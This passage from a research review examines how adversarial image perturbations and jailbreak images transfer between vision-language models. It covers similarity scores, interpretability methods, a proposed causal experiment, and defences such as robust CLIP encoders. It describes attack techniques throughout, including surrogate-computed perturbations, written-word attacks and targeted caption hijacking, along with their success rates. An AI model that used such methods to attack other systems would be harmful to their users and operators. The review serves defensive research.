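They also tried to raise transfer by training a Qwen model to imitate a Gemma model's answers to harmless requests, which increased the overlap between the two from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the Qwen model then worked better on the Gemma model, and two other pairs gave similar results. This is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, even without examples of harmful answers. But the training changed both the Qwen model's answers and its representations, so we can't tell from the experiment which change increased transfer.

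A more recent result suggests that similarity can be a misleading predictor of transfer between model families. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared language models from three families, after excluding outliers. Within a family, pairs with higher CKA strongly tended to have more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, more similar pairs tended to have somewhat less transfer, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlations for three other similarity measures also changed sign, ranging from 0.57 to 0.74 within families and from −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

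One possible reason is that safety training varies more between families than within them. If the models in one family are only weakly trained to refuse harmful requests, jailbreaks from any surrogate may succeed against them, however different it is from them. Whatever the cause, a company with a new kind of model would mainly compare it with other families, where the score ranked the threats in the wrong order.

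### The best predictor depends on the attack

Another approach is to check which components two models share, without measuring their representations. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) does this with 60 detectors that classify face images as real or manipulated. The detectors are image classifiers, not general multimodal models, but the study controls for shared components unusually well.

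The researchers built 60 detectors by combining six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet and face recognition) and five sets of training images. They transferred perturbations, limited to 8/255 under the maximum norm, between all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. They counted only images that the victim had classified correctly before the attack.

To isolate the effect of a shared backbone, they compared pairs of models that had the same combination of pretraining and training images but differed in whether they shared a backbone. They did the same for the other properties. The table gives the average increase in transfer rate, in percentage points, for two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT computes a perturbation that still works after small rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

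| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

A shared backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, but shared pretraining mattered most for CW-EOT. No single similarity score for a pair of models could reproduce both rankings, so predicting transfer also requires knowing the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives detectors similar sensitivities to small changes, while shared data leads them to learn the same non-robust features. They did not measure gradients or representations, so this remains a conjecture. They also trained each detector only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

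For multimodal models, the results are a reason to distinguish an encoder's design from its training. Two products that contain CLIP's original encoder share its design, training data and weights, but if two companies train the same design on different images, their encoders share only the design. The label "same encoder" could refer to either case, and the detector results suggest that transfer might differ between them.

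The study also shows why an average forecast can understate the risk. A perturbation from a randomly chosen surrogate fooled a victim 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. But for 96.4% of the images, at least one perturbation from some surrogate worked. When the researchers excluded surrogates that had the victim's backbone or all of its manipulated training images, the figure was still 64.5%. These last two figures are upper limits, because an attacker would need feedback from the victim to find the right perturbation for each image. Still, estimating exposure requires knowing about the most dangerous surrogates, and the average surrogate may not represent them well.

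### Do larger models become more alike?

If similarity does lead to transfer, attacks might spread more widely as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which items are close together and which are far apart.

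*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) argues that if models' representations converge, adversarial examples should transfer more. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) applies the convergence hypothesis to multimodal models. Its detector recognises perturbed images by a characteristic direction in a model's representations, and the researchers reasoned that a direction found in one model should also work in another. The two models' representations did not match directly, so the researchers first had to learn a linear map between them from ordinary inputs.

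The main objection from 2026 is that the evidence for convergence depends on the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider models can have higher CKA by chance. For independent random vectors with d dimensions, measured on n inputs, CKA is approximately

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated vectors of 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5, and those of 4,096 dimensions about 0.8. Real representations usually vary mainly in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline but does not remove it. The problem is much smaller for neighbour overlap, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not the model's width.

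Deeper models also have more chances of a high similarity score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and a deeper model has more layers to compare.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a bicycle might be paired with a caption about soup, and recalculated the score. They took a high value from these shuffled comparisons, τ, as the new zero point. A raw score s then becomes

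(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ. If the raw score is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, for example, the corrected score is only 0.25.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA.

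Other measures suggest more agreement. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the directions between items in 44 vision and language encoders. After they rotated one model's representations to match another's, the direction from "cat" to "dog", for instance, was often similar in both. The average cosine between corresponding concept directions was 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for a vision model paired with a language model. The concepts' positions matched less well, with averages of 0.41 and 0.25.

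Directions seem more relevant to attacks than neighbours, because a perturbation moves an image's representation in some direction. But Shang and colleagues measured directions between ordinary images and concepts, and a perturbation may move the representation in a direction that is rare among ordinary images. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more on common words than on rare ones, and they expect little agreement on inputs very unlike the training data. An adversarial image may be such an input, even if it looks ordinary to a person.

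Attack results so far do not clearly confirm the prediction that transfer increases with scale. Some larger encoders were poor surrogates, and newer commercial models were not consistently easier to attack. But the models compared differed in many ways besides scale, so these results do not refute the prediction either.

### Similar representations can hide different weaknesses

Even a properly corrected score can miss the differences an attacker exploits. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which ordinary inputs vary most, but an attack may use a direction in which they hardly vary.

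Suppose two models each represent a photograph with two numbers. In both models, the first number is 10 for a bicycle and −10 for anything else. The second is 1 or −1, depending on a faint texture, and the two models respond to unrelated textures. Each model multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, adds the results, and answers "bicycle" if the sum is positive. Both models are always right on ordinary photographs, and if each texture is equally common in photographs with and without bicycles, their CKA is 0.9999.

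An attacker now amplifies the first model's texture until its second number falls from 1 to −9. This lowers the bicycle score from 1.2 to −0.8, and the model's output is wrong. If the perturbation does not affect the second model's texture, that model still outputs "bicycle", so the attack fails to transfer even though the two models look almost identical by CKA.

Experiments on language models also suggest that shared information need not drive behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to a range of models. Among 14 of them, representations were more similar on problems that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. In a separate check, networks with random weights had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), so a high score can come from the architecture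 alone.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the classifier to other models, it was right 66% of the time. When they removed the relevant information from the representations, only 1.5–5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that the models share this information but barely use it.

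That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The classifier had found little shared information to remove. But the method would be useful for studying transfer, because a researcher could remove the features that two multimodal models share and test whether perturbations still transfer between them. If the perturbations still transferred, those features would not be the cause.

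### What a fair test needs

A fair test of prediction needs held-out model pairs, and preferably held-out models. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 38 of them. If a researcher holds out pairs at random, a forecasting method can learn which victim models are fragile and which are robust without learning anything about similarity. Holding out a whole encoder family would come closer to the situation of a company with a new model.

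The test also has to control for shared encoders and training data. Two models with the same encoder will usually have similar visual representations, and attacks may well transfer often between them, but developers who already know about the shared encoder learn nothing new from the similarity score. The score should still predict transfer among pairs that share the same components to the same degree. Mamede and colleagues' matched comparisons are a good example of how to control for this.

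Finally, the forecasts have to beat the simple rule that attacks transfer within an encoder family and fail otherwise. Suppose that 20 of 100 held-out pairs share an encoder family, and that attacks transfer in 18 of those 20 pairs and in 8 of the other 80. The rule is right for 18 + 72 = 90 pairs, and so is a similarity score that only detects the encoder family. A useful score would have to identify some of the eight pairs where attacks transfer between families, without wrongly predicting transfer for too many of the other 72.

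The following table compares the main analyses in four studies with these requirements.

| Study | Held-out models | Control for shared components and data | Comparison with a family rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klause and Bunzel | No, random split | No | No, only with the average |
| Angell and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | No | Partly, by separating families | No |
| Mamede and colleagues | No | Yes, but without a similarity score | No |

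None of the four studies meets all three requirements, and none tested multimodal models. Gupta and colleagues compared the representations of multimodal models, but they used the scores to interpret their results, not to predict transfer between new pairs. The Prismatic collection would be a practical starting point, because its models differ in known components and researchers have already run attacks on them. A researcher could fit a predictor on some of its encoders and publish predictions for the others before computing the perturbations.

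## What can interpretability tools show about a transferred perturbation?

Interpretability tools let researchers inspect a model's internal activations, and some also let them change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Unlike a similarity score, which compares two models with a single number, these tools could in principle identify the part of each model that a perturbation exploits. Researchers have found such a part for one visible kind of attack, in which the attacker writes a misleading word on the picture. The evidence on faint perturbations is still mostly correlational. No published study seems to have found a component in the surrogate, matched it to one in the victim and shown that the attack depends on both.

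### Heat maps and embedding plots

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each region contributes to a model's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from a layer that holds several grids of activations, one for each channel. If Aₖ is the grid for channel k and y is the score of the output, the map is

max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ),

where wₖ is the average gradient of y with respect to the values in Aₖ. A region is bright if it strongly activates channels that raise the score.

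In *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM maps to support the idea that a perturbation transfers better when the attacker computes it on images with more varied content. Their method adds random written words to the photograph during the computation. For a photograph of a cat, the map's highlighted area stayed on the cat when they made ordinary pixel changes or blended in another picture, but moved away from it when they added words.

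Cheng and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to plot an encoder's vectors for many altered copies of an image. Copies with pixel changes moved away from the original in roughly one direction. Copies with a blended picture, a pasted patch or written words moved at increasingly large angles to that direction. They treat this angle as a measure of how much new meaning a method adds.

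These figures show the altered photographs that go into the attack, not the finished perturbation's effect on a victim model. They show that written words change an encoder's response, as expected for an encoder that can read text. The link to transfer is a hypothesis, and three ways of adding content are too few to test it. The angle also depends on which images the researchers include, because PCA's directions are calculated from those images. A better test would keep the method fixed, vary only the words, and check whether words that produce larger angles also produce more transfer.

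Even a map of the perturbed image in the victim model would not show why the attack transferred. Suppose the model now answers "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". The map for "motorcycle" will probably differ from the map for "bicycle" because it explains a different output, so the difference may be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause. Two models can also have identical maps while responding to different patterns in the same region.

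Concepts are especially hard to locate in an image when a model uses CLIP's encoder. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether the image token that most strongly activated a concept, such as "cat", actually covered the cat. With a small Gemma language model, it did for 20.1% of concepts using CLIP's encoder and 92.7% using DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. A strongly activated patch in a CLIP-based model may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the image.

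Attention weights have a similar weakness. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in ten models. The heads that gave the most attention weight to the image were not necessarily the ones that contributed most to the answer.

### Restoring clean activations

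Activation patching gives causal evidence because it changes the model's computation. The researcher runs a model on a clean image and on a damaged copy, then runs the damaged copy again with one component's activations replaced by their clean values. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures each run by Δ, the score of the correct word minus the score of an incorrect one. The component's effect is

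Δ(patched) − Δ(damaged).

If Δ is 4 on the clean image, −2 on the damaged image and 1 after the patch, patching the component restores 3 of the 6 lost points.

The closest published work to a test of transfer uses ordinary damage instead of adversarial perturbations. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, studied seven models on blurred, noisy and dark photographs. They kept only images that a model handled correctly when clean and wrongly when damaged, so the damage accounts for every error they tried to repair. They ranked each image token i by

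rᵢ = (cᵢ − dᵢ)·gᵢ,

where cᵢ is its clean vector, dᵢ its damaged vector, and gᵢ the gradient of the log-probability of the model's original answer. A token ranks highly if the damage changed it in a way that matters for that answer.

The table shows how many vision encoder tokens the researchers had to restore to repair half as many answers as they repaired by restoring all of them. The last column gives the repair limit, which is the language model layer beyond which restoring every image token repairs fewer than half as many answers as restoring them where they enter the model.

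| Model | Highest-ranked tokens | Tokens in random order | Repair limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 10.0 of 32 layers |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 150.6 | 14.1 of 28 layers |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 17.4 of 36 layers |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 13.0 of 32 layers |

Beyond the repair limit, restoring the image tokens does little because the language model has already copied the relevant image information into the question tokens. In the five models the researchers checked, simple classifiers could still read the right answer from activations at those depths. Information can therefore be present in a layer where changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer.

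Bhutani and colleagues also forecast the repair limit of a model they had left out. Using clean photographs, they replaced the model's image tokens with those of a plain grey image at various layers and found the layer at which this stopped destroying the answers. To get the forecast, they added the average gap between the equivalent layer and the repair limit in the other six models. The forecasts were off by 1.53 layers on average, compared with 3.65 for a forecast that assumed the same relative depth in every model. This method predicts where a repair works in a new model, but it doesn't predict whether an attack transfers.

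A successful repair does not identify what caused the error. On one of the two main benchmarks, the repair limit within any model differed by at most 1.44 layers between blur, noise and low light, so it seems to reflect how the model handles images in general. If an adversarial perturbation made a model miss a bicycle, restoring the tokens that cover the wheels might correct the answer just by giving the language model a clean view of a wheel. To show that the perturbation works through those tokens, a researcher would have to show that restoring them corrects adversarial errors more often than equally severe errors caused by blur.

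A component can matter even if changing it alone has little effect. When Kim and colleagues disabled single attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. Other heads can compensate for a disabled one, so the researchers disabled many different groups of heads and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression's predictions correlated with the actual scores at above 0.88 in every model. Researchers who restore one head at a time could easily miss a perturbation that acts through a similar group.

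### Reading a word at every layer

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *Corrupted but Correct* to examine how Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes adversarial images. The logit lens applies the model's last step to an intermediate vector to rank the possible next words at each layer. They perturbed 200 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make the model write "A coconut." They classed 38 images as susceptible, 153 as resistant and nine as intermediate.

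Where visual vectors enter the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up the ranking by an average of 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for a sample of resistant ones. By the last layer, "coconut" ranked 3,754 places higher than on clean images for the susceptible group but 1,580 places lower for the resistant group. The researchers conclude that the language model, not the encoder, determines whether the attack succeeds. If this held for transferred attacks, it would conflict with the evidence that captioning attacks mostly lose their effect in the victim's encoder.

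The way they sorted the images gives a reason to doubt their conclusion. They classed an image as resistant when the first stage of the attack, which targeted only the vision encoder, failed to bring the loss below a threshold. The resistant and susceptible images therefore differed at the encoder from the start, and the shift in rank there was 58% larger for the susceptible images.

Another central measurement is doubtful. After the word "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, both clean and perturbed. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an architectural constant, but a model that uses the picture should rank "coconut" differently for a bowl of fruit and a train. More likely, the measurement did not depend on the image at all. The researchers acknowledge that their layer-by-layer results are correlational. They could not get activation patching to work on this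 model, and they did not report transfer results.

### Sparse autoencoders on perturbed images

Sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features, could help a researcher find a specific possible explanation to test. For instance, a perturbation might make a photograph of a bicycle activate a "motorcycle" feature.

So far, researchers have mainly used these features to detect perturbed images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) added autoencoders with 32,768 features to a small Qwen2.5-VL model. The researchers selected the features that were more active on perturbed images than on clean ones, then flagged any image that activated unusually many of them. Detection became stable only with at least 128 features, so the perturbations left a trace spread across many features.

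The trace also depended on the attack. When the researchers selected features using one attack and tested them on another, features from the projector became much less useful, while features from the first layer of the vision encoder still worked well. Different attacks may leave a similar fine texture that early layers detect, but have different effects deeper in the model.

Interpretability tools may detect a perturbation's fine texture without showing why the model fails, because the same texture might also be present in perturbed images that the model describes correctly. To study transfer, researchers would compare images that fooled the victim model with equally perturbed images that did not, and look for features that separate the two groups. Even then, unusual features would need careful interpretation, because *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that feature patterns also shift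 on difficult photographs that no attacker has altered.

Perturbed inputs may also lie outside the data the autoencoder was trained on. The detection study found almost no difference in reconstruction error between clean and perturbed images, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Suppose an autoencoder normally leaves a squared error of 40, and missing the one change that makes the attack work adds 1. The total error would rise by only 2.5%, even though the list of features would leave out the change that explains the attack.

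Kravets and colleagues found a clear mismatch when they applied text-trained autoencoders to image tokens. In Gemma models, the image tokens fitted poorly in early layers and better in later ones, while in a Llama model the fit did not improve with depth. The researchers solved the problem by training the projector to produce vectors that the autoencoder could reconstruct. This training changes the model, so the autoencoder's results may no longer explain how the original model responded to an attack.

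### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing aims to show how features activate one another on the way to an answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B. They replaced parts of each layer of the language model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a part does to its input. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is then

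A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Human experts group the features with the largest contributions into a readable circuit, and the researchers test it by changing feature activations.

A researcher could trace one circuit for a clean bicycle photograph and another for its perturbed version, then look for the first important difference. But the method freezes the attention patterns at their values for each input, which is the only reason the contributions in a circuit add up exactly. If the perturbation works by changing where the model attends, the two circuits will differ, but comparing them won't show why the attention changed. Part of the attack's effect could also end up in the method's error terms, which hold whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce and are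 left unexplained.

The largest gap is that these circuits start after the vision encoder. Yang and colleagues examined the encoder only through attention maps, so their method could not explain why a captioning attack loses its effect there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces circuits inside image encoders, including CLIP's. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, removing a circuit's features at one layer of CLIP reduced the activation of the circuit's later features by about 54%, compared with 31% for randomly chosen features. The circuits therefore capture real connections, but the tests used unperturbed ImageNet photographs.

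### Matching parts across two models

To explain transfer, a researcher has to find corresponding parts in two models, which is harder than explaining an error in one. The models may have different numbers of layers and tokens, and may feed visual information into the language model differently. For example, LLaVA passes image vectors through a projector, whereas Llama-3.2-Vision uses separate attention layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* needed a different patching method for each of the four model families it studied.

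Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data, so they do not remove this difficulty. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and several sets of features can achieve this. One autoencoder might represent a bicycle as "wheel" plus "pedals", while another has a single feature for whole bicycles. If a perturbation activates "engine" in one model and "motorcycle" in the other, the researcher cannot tell from the labels whether it exploited the same weakness in both.

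Two encoders can have the same feature and still respond differently to the same picture. *Interpreting vision transformers* describes a feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the grid of patches. If a second model resizes the image or divides it differently, the corner may fall across two patches and go undetected.

Researchers can match components most reliably between models that share an encoder, because each unit in one copy corresponds to the same unit in the other. For unrelated encoders, they could match components by behaviour, such as heads or features that respond to the same ordinary photographs. This assumes that the components also respond alike to perturbed photographs, which is part of what the experiment needs to establish.

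### Attention heads that read written words

A misleading word written on a picture can make CLIP misclassify it, and researchers have found and altered a mechanism behind this error. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five CLIP models of different sizes. They first trained simple classifiers to identify the written word from each layer's summary vector. These classifiers did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the model, and were more than 99% accurate at the last layer.

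To find the heads responsible, the researchers placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention fell on that region. A few heads in the second half of the model scored very high. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the researchers switched heads off one at a time by removing their contribution to the summary vector. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1%. At most 10.1% of a model's heads stayed off.

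On images from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points. The model with the largest gain improved from 46.7% to 68.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.66 points to 82.6%. The remaining gap of about 14 points may exist because other components also carry information about written words, or because the words covered useful parts of the pictures.

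Hufe and colleagues could also weaken or strengthen the attack by changing where the selected heads put their attention. The written word had less influence on the answer when they shifted more attention to the summary token itself, and more influence when they shifted it back to the picture. Because the effect changed in both directions, this is strong evidence that these heads help cause the error.

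Written words are easier to study than a faint perturbation. Researchers know the text and its location, and can place any word on any photograph. Reading is also a useful skill that CLIP learns from captioned images, so one can reasonably expect some heads to specialise in it. A faint perturbation covers the whole image, has no readable content, and can change with every photograph and surrogate. Adversarial patches fall in between, since they are visible and confined to one area. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposes a mechanistic defence against them in models that control robots.

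The result also applies to only part of an adapter-style model. Switching off the heads keeps written words out of CLIP's summary vector, but LLaVA's projector uses the patch vectors instead. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that the words can still reach the language model through those vectors.

Still, the study is a useful template for research on transfer. The researchers applied the same functional test to each of the five models and found a suitable set of heads every time. They did not need the heads to be in the same positions across models.

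### The missing experiment

A causal test of transfer would combine these methods on two open models, a surrogate and a victim. Perturbations computed on the surrogate should fool the victim often, but also fail often enough that the successes and failures can be compared.

1. The researcher computes perturbations on the surrogate and selects photographs that both models describe correctly when clean. One group contains the perturbed photographs that fool both models, and the other contains those that fool only the surrogate.
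2. In each model, the researcher looks for groups of heads, tokens or features that the perturbation changes more than random noise of the same size does. Ranking them by their change multiplied by the gradient, as Bhutani and colleagues did, picks out the changes that matter for the answer.
3. The researcher matches these groups across the two models by their responses to ordinary photographs that played no part in the attack.
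4. The researcher runs the victim on the perturbed photographs, restores the clean activations of the matched group alone, and counts how many correct descriptions return.
5. In the reverse test, the researcher copies the perturbed activations of the same group into the victim's run on the clean photographs. If the group carries the attack, the wrong descriptions should appear.
6. The researcher finds the corresponding group in a third model, records a forecast of which perturbations will fool it, and only then checks that model's answers.

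Suppose 200 perturbed photographs fool both models. Suppose also that restoring a whole layer repairs 190 of the victim's descriptions, restoring the matched group repairs 120, and restoring random groups of the same size repairs 15 on average. The matched group would then account for 63% of the 190 possible repairs, compared with 8% for a random group. But if restoring the same group also repaired 63% of equally severe errors caused by blur, the group would probably carry visual information in general and not be a weakness specific to the attack.

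The photographs that fool only the surrogate provide another check. If the matched group explains transfer, the perturbations in these photographs should change the group strongly in the surrogate but only weakly in the victim. If they change it equally strongly in both models, something else must determine whether the attack succeeds.

In the sixth step, the researcher must make a forecast without using the third model's descriptions of the perturbed photographs. The researcher could run only that model's vision encoder on the photographs and measure how far the matched group moves. A correct forecast would show that the explanation applies beyond the two models used to develop it. However, this method still requires perturbed photographs, and a forecast from clean data alone would be more useful to a company that wants to estimate its risk before anyone computes an attack.

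The experiment is practical for captioning attacks on small open models. Cheng and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to compute perturbations for 300 photographs. Matching components between the two encoders would probably take more work than computing the attack, especially if the encoders share no training history.

Researchers outside the companies could not repeat the central steps on closed commercial models, because these models do not expose their internal activations. They could instead use a mechanism found in open models to design two sets of perturbations of equal magnitude, one that strongly activates the mechanism and one that does not. If only the first set fooled a closed model, that would suggest the model has a similar weakness, but only someone with access to its activations could check this by restoring their original values.

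## What does the missing explanation mean for the design of defences?

Developers have to protect their models before anyone has run a causal test of transfer, so they base their defences on incomplete explanations. Each explanation suggests a different defence, and some of the suggestions conflict.

| Proposed cause of transfer | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|
| Models learn the same fragile patterns from their data | Train the vision encoder on perturbed images, or train several models to use different patterns |
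| The models' gradients point in similar directions | Train several models whose gradients point in different directions |
| Compressed features overlap in the same way | Reduce the overlap |
| Models represent inputs in similar ways | Push a model's representations away from those of public models |
| Projectors pass images to the language model in similar ways | Keep the projectors different |

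Reducing the overlap between features is the suggestion with the weakest support. When Stevinson and colleagues gave image classifiers enough dimensions to keep ten classes apart, the classifiers were still almost as easy to attack. The other suggestions have all led to practical proposals.

### Training vision encoders to resist perturbations

In adversarial training, a developer computes new perturbations throughout training and teaches the model to give the right output despite them. If transfer depends on fragile patterns that many models share, an encoder trained this way should give an attacker fewer of them to exploit. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that defences for multimodal models have concentrated on CLIP's vision encoder because so many models contain it.

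Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, the robust version of CLIP's encoder that later studies use most. For each training image x, they looked for the perturbed image z within the budget that moved the encoder's output furthest, and then trained the encoder to reduce that distance:

L = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²,

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ is CLIP's original encoder. Because FARE's output stays close to CLIP's, a developer can put it into an existing model without retraining the projector or the language model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing that CLIP's own training had needed.

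Targeted perturbations of at most 4/255 made LLaVA write a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 trials when it used ordinary CLIP, and in none when it used FARE. But FARE also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on general questions and from 37.1% to 27.6% on questions about text in photographs. When the encoders classified images on their own, average accuracy over 13 collections fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

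FARE also helped against jailbreak images computed directly on the defended model. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests with CLIP and to 15 with FARE. Without a perturbation, it gave 12 and 13, so the attack added 12 harmful answers with CLIP and 2 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

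FARE's protection weakened under larger budgets and stronger attacks. When Malik and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, targeted attacks on the FARE version of LLaVA largely succeeded again. The table gives average results for their strongest untargeted attack at that budget. AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder the same size as CLIP's, trained from the start on a very large web collection, using perturbed images and captions.

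| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Question accuracy, unaltered | Question accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with perturbed images also used to train the rest of the model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE could improve only so far because its output had to stay close to CLIP's. The comparison does not isolate this cause, since AdvXLCLIP-L also learned from far more data. Even so, AdvXLCLIP-L's results are better than FARE's in every column, so the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs need not be large. However, developers have to train the projector and the language model to fit the new encoder, and the model still gets about three in four answers wrong when attacked.

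### What robust models have in common

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transfer, but only from undefended surrogates. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP lowered the caption score of ordinary LLaVA from 115.5 to 25.5. LLaVA with FARE scored 108.8 under the same perturbations. The researchers concluded that transfer attacks no longer succeed, but an attacker can download FARE and use it as a surrogate.

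Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by changing LLaVA's encoder while keeping its language model and projector fixed. TeCoA and Sim-CLIP, like FARE, are versions of CLIP's encoder further trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often perturbations of at most 4/255 made the model answer a question wrongly. Each row is a surrogate and each column is a victim, so the diagonal shows direct attacks.

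| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Attacks from ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders, but attacks from one robust encoder to another were 43–91% as successful as direct attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacks from CLIP still fooled the robust encoders less than 1% of the time, while attacks from other robust encoders fooled them 24–35% of the time.

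These rates probably understate the danger, because Wang and colleagues deliberately used a simple attack. It succeeded on only 35.0% of questions against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, while a stronger attack by Schlarmann and colleagues reduced that model's accuracy to zero at the same budget.

The pattern also appeared among image classifiers. For each classifier, the researchers made a coarse map of the gradient, showing whether increasing each colour value in a picture raises the loss, lowers it, or hardly changes it. Maps from ordinary classifiers looked like noise and had almost nothing in common. Maps from adversarially trained classifiers concentrated on the object in the picture and resembled each other, even when the architectures differed.

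Perturbations also transferred somewhat better between the robust classifiers, but still rarely. At 4/255, they succeeded 5.8% of the time on average over all pairs of robust classifiers, while the same attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. Direct attacks on the robust classifiers succeeded only 14–42% of the time, so transferred attacks succeeded on average about 18% as often as direct ones.

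Dividing the transfer rate by the direct rate shows how much of the remaining weakness the models share, but a user who wants to know the risk needs the undivided transfer rate. By that measure, adversarial training still protected these classifiers well at small budgets, so the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for them at those budgets. At 16/255 the protection was much weaker, with an average transfer rate of 37.2%.

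Wang and colleagues attribute the shared weakness to the common aim of robustness, but shared starting weights and training data may also contribute. FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP all started from CLIP's weights and were trained on the same photographs, and they shared much more of their weakness than the four classifiers did. An experiment could separate the two causes by applying the same kind of adversarial training to encoders with unrelated starting weights and data.

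### Models trained to fail differently

A perturbation that fools one model in an ensemble is harmless if the other models outvote that model. Ensemble defences therefore train several models to have different weaknesses. *DVERGE* (2020) is based directly on the non-robust features account. It predates today's multimodal models and concerns image classifiers, but its method shows how that account can guide the design of a defence.

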